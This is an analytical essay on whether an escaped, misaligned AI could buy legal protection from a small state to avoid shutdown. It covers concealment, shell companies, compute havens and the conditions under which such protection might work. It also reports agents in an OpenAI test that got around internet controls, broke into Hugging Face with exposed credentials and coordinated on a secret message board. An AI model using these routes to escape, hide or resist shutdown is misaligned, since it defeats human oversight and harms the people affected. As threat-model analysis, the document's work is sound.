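A government that refused to help with takedowns would lower the right-hand side, but only for copies on its own soil. Suppose 100 copies are running and the authorities remove 20% each week. If ten of the copies are in the protected country, the authorities can reach only 90, so they remove 18 in the first week instead of 20, a small difference. The protected copies would survive, though, and any of them could restart the others. An undiscovered copy would be just as useful, and the AI would not have to pay a government for it.

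Contractors can provide some human help, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, without a diplomatic passport or any other special legal status. Qu and colleagues note that AI agents can already use platforms to hire people for tasks in the physical world.

Legal protection looks most attractive to a misaligned AI as a way to gain time, since lawyers are good at delay, but most of the rights take a long time to buy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a narrow period after an AI escapes when it is capable but still depends on a few identifiable computers. The AI would benefit most from protection during this period, but it is unlikely to have a zone agreement ready so soon after escaping.

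### Acting without a legal identity

In 2024, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a threat model in which AI agents escape human control, acquire resources and run more copies of themselves. METR held that such agents could obtain computing power without legal legitimacy, though this was a forecast about systems more capable than those of the time. If the forecast is right, an AI has little need to buy legal protection just to get started.

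Since then, AI agents with no company or passport of their own have done serious harm outside their developer's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with some of its safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that from 8 July, agents running on the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They used other people's exposed credentials and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day.

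The agents therefore had internet access for about twelve days before containment began. An ordinary shell company can be set up in that time, but a Grenadian passport takes six to eight months. The agents also had help without hiring anyone, because they worked together through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

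The agents were trying to solve their test tasks, not to live independently, and they ran on computers that OpenAI paid for. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can break into other organisations' systems without any legal standing, but much weaker evidence that they could fund themselves for a year while people looked for them.

METR later studied what AI systems could do inside the companies that build them. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that METR concluded that models at four leading companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals. An AI running secretly on its developer's machines would already have computing power and electricity, so it would gain nothing from a flag or a charter until it had to leave.

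Concealment was also enough without legal protection in one planning exercise in Washington. A participant recalls in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* that the players agreed to shut down the AI internationally but took a few months to do it. By then, a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players thought it would probably outmanoeuvre them. The result of such an exercise depends heavily on what its designers and players assume AI can do, so this one shows only that experienced people found the story plausible.

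### What a friendly government could offer

Offshore finance gives a first reason to take legal protection seriously. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) expects AI firms to avoid regulation by putting each part of their business where the rules are weakest. He imagines a firm that sells election misinformation, with a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm licensed from Ireland, a leased data centre in Brazil, and profits routed through Guernsey. As with a chain of shell companies, an investigator would need help from several governments to understand the business.

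Nussbaum also mentions flags of convenience, a worldwide system that shipowners have built to choose which country's rules apply to them, even though ships are huge and easy to track. He infers that governments will find it even harder to control who owns and operates software. This is persuasive for software that runs on a laptop. But the most capable AI systems need large data centres, which are easier to control than ships in one respect, because they stay in one place.

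Nussbaum was writing about human firms that want to avoid rules. These firms already have directors, bank accounts and people who can answer a bank's questions. An AI acting for itself would have to find substitutes for all of these, so the comparison shows that the offshore system is permissive, but not that an AI could use it unaided.

If an AI did find a willing government, the most direct benefit would be that the government could refuse foreign requests to seize the AI's servers. Police normally need a foreign government's consent to search a building in its country. Even a government that intended to agree might take months to do so, and its courts could take longer.

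A refusal would also turn a technical problem into a diplomatic one, though the argument for this is much stronger if the server is in the country protecting the AI than if it is abroad. If a company from a small island rents a server in Virginia, a Virginia court can order the server switched off, and the island can do little more than complain. *The Fugitive Model*, on the blog Global Drafts, imagines "compute havens", countries that attract AI systems by letting them hold property and make contracts. It goes too far in arguing that once an AI had incorporated in one, shutting it down on a foreign server would become a diplomatic incident.

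The government could also recognize the AI's contracts as lawful, so that a company the AI controls could lease a warehouse or sue a supplier. This would be useful, but an ordinary company in Delaware or Britain can do the same.

The most distinctive benefit is that the government might gain an interest in the AI's survival. Dominica's citizenship programme was worth almost two-fifths of the country's GDP in 2024, and the government defended it for as long as it could. A government that relied as heavily on income from an AI's company would have a strong motive to doubt foreign accusations against the AI. The AI might also do work that would be hard to replace at short notice, such as running the tax office.

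The researcher Carl Shulman took this idea much further on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He argued that an escaped AI could offer advanced technology to governments that had fallen behind, in return for server farms and workers to build robots. These governments might accept because some of the benefits would be easy to verify and each would fear that a rival would take the deal. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that even China or Russia would be foolish enough to accept, though he thought an AI might get them to agree by pretending to be a human group.

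Shulman's examples are North Korea, China and Russia, which have armies and industry. The AI he describes has enormously valuable technology and may be able to threaten governments as well as pay them. An AI that powerful would have little reason to deal with a microstate, while a weaker one that might want a microstate's help would have much less to offer.

### Why the protection would probably fail

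Legal protection and concealment work against each other. To use a government's protection, someone has to tell foreign police that the servers belong to a protected company, which reveals where the servers are. The AI could hide its role behind human owners, but it would then still be relying on concealment, because the protection would depend on the police never learning who is in control.

Almost every right for sale also needs human signatures, from the agent who forms a company to the minister who approves a passport. Any of these people could talk to a journalist, steal the money or cooperate with a foreign prosecutor to avoid prison.

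Legal status would also give the authorities a legal entity to act against. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law might one day treat a self-funding AI as a limited legal person, so that a court could fine it or freeze its funds. They warn that full legal personality could shield people who use AI to cause harm from liability, so they would keep some liability for anyone who enables or benefits from the AI. Registration under rules like these would burden a misaligned AI.

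To operate worldwide, an AI would also need five kinds of physical infrastructure, according to Gruetzemacher: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. It could survive in one region with only some of these. A microstate might control a power station and the place where an internet cable comes ashore, but it doesn't make advanced chips, and other countries control the far end of the cable.

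Electricity could be a problem even without foreign pressure. A server with eight high-end AI chips uses roughly 10 kilowatts, so 100 such servers need about a megawatt before cooling. A grid that serves 12,000 people may have only a few megawatts of capacity. Residents and whoever ships the island's fuel would notice if a new customer took a large part of that capacity.

Foreign governments could also use the methods that worked against Nauru's offshore banks and the Caribbean passport programmes. Those disputes were about money laundering and migration. A government that believed a dangerous AI was running on the island would probably act faster and accept greater losses.

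It might even use force. Some governments claim a right to attack an armed group in another country without that country's consent, if the group has carried out an armed attack and the country is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Turkey justified its 1996 operations in northern Iraq this way. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, predicts that the spread of AI weapons will leave the least developed countries most exposed to attack on these grounds, because they are least able to stop groups that use such weapons. She would remove "unable" from the doctrine.

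Many lawyers dispute the doctrine, and even its supporters require an armed attack or an imminent threat of one. Terranova writes about human groups that use AI, so her article doesn't settle whether an AI by itself could count as a group. Foreign governments would have no good legal basis for bombing an AI company that quietly earned money on an island, so the island's sovereignty would give the company some protection.

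Sovereignty offers less certain protection against hacking. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) explains that governments disagree about whether sovereignty forbids foreign intrusions into a country's computers. A firm rule against intrusions would protect governments but also limit their own operations abroad. A government that rejects the rule could disable the island's servers remotely and deny that it had broken international law. Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with an AI established in several countries would require governments either to coordinate or to violate other countries' sovereignty.

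### An offer to an indebted island

An imaginary island has a government budget of $100 million and a debt payment it can't meet. A lawyer and a consultant arrive on behalf of what they believe is a foreign technology company. An AI system controls the company and pays them. They offer the government $10 million a year for a company charter, permission to build a small data centre, and a promise that only the island's own courts can order it to close.

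They could also ask for other rights. The costs and delays below are rough. Those for companies, citizenship and zones are based on real cases, while most of the others are estimates.

| Right | Cost | Delay | Who must accept it | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company charter | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Hours or days | Banks, suppliers | A bank asks which human controls the company |
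| Citizenship for a helper | $105,000 or more | Months | Border officers, banks | It protects the helper and not the AI |
| Ship registration | Fees, plus a ship | Days or weeks | Ports, insurers, navies | The ship needs fuel, repairs and a data link |
| Country-code domain | The price of a web address | Minutes | The registry | It gives no legal protection |
| Satellite filing | Fees, plus satellites and launches | Years | The ITU, other governments | No launch company or regulator agrees to help |
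| Diplomatic post for a helper | Unknown, and perhaps a bribe | Months | The country of the posting | That country refuses to accept the appointment |
| Zone with its own law | Many millions of dollars | Years | Courts, later governments | A new government repeals the law |

Legal-tender status would add nothing the AI could use, and other governments would be very unlikely to recognise the data centre as a state.

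The charter and the web address are the only quick and cheap items, and the web address gives no legal protection. The AI doesn't need this island for a charter, because many other places sell companies, including the American states, whose companies no longer have to tell the federal government who owns them. A zone comes closest to real protection, but Próspera's promoter raised more than $166 million, had human founders and well-known investors, and still lost the zone's legal basis.

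The finance minister has good reasons to accept the offer, since the money equals 10% of the budget and the company appears to be an ordinary investor. The bank is likely to be the first difficulty, because it wants to know who owns the company. The lawyer names a nominee. If the bank is satisfied, the chip supplier may ask similar questions, because some governments restrict where advanced chips can go.

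Suppose the data centre opens anyway. A year later a foreign government concludes that an escaped AI is running there, and asks the island to seize the equipment. The minister may refuse at first, because he doesn't want to lose the income or admit a mistake. The foreign government then threatens to cut off the island's banking links and aid. If these are worth more than $10 million a year, as they would be for most small states, he has little reason to keep refusing.

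He could also seize the data centre. The company might bring an arbitration claim, but a tribunal would take years to rule, long after the servers had been shut down, and would probably award money at best. It would also ask who the investor was. An AI has even less protection than a human developer against a government that changes its mind, because it can't safely appear in court as the injured party.

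The purchase could still do harm before it failed. If the island argued for two months before cooperating, the AI might use that time to copy itself elsewhere. But it would have spent a year's payment and revealed its location to get those two months. Most AI systems in this position would probably do better to spend the money on an ordinary company and concealment.

### When protection could work

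A great power could change this judgement by protecting the seller. Old tankers became harder to stop when Russia openly protected them, although the ships themselves were no better. A nuclear-armed patron could protect a data centre on an island in the same way. But it would probably rather have the data centre on its own territory, where it could study or take control of the AI, and the island would then have little left to sell.

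Human allies who knew they were working for an AI would help it more than hired intermediaries would. They could prepare consistent answers for banks and keep working after a newspaper exposed the company. They might act for money or out of conviction. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release self-funding agents deliberately as open-ended experiments, so an AI's first allies could be the people who built it. Such allies would also make concealment easier, so the AI might need the island's help even less.

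A misaligned AI would also benefit from large computing facilities on the seller's own soil, especially if they had a local power supply and a stock of spare chips. It could then keep running even if foreign governments blocked new deliveries. Nauru and Dominica are poorly suited to this. A middle-sized country with cheap energy and big data centres would be a much more serious host, and it would be better able to resist pressure.

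The last condition is slow or divided enforcement, which may be the most likely of the four. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players acting as senior American officials had to establish who was responsible for a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents before they could shape an international response. A chartered company with a plausible human owner would make responsibility harder to establish, because some governments could reasonably say that the evidence pointed to an ordinary criminal. Others might have their own reasons to delay, as Greece and Malta did when the EU wanted to ban services for Russian oil. The island would only have to keep the servers running while larger countries argued about who owned them.
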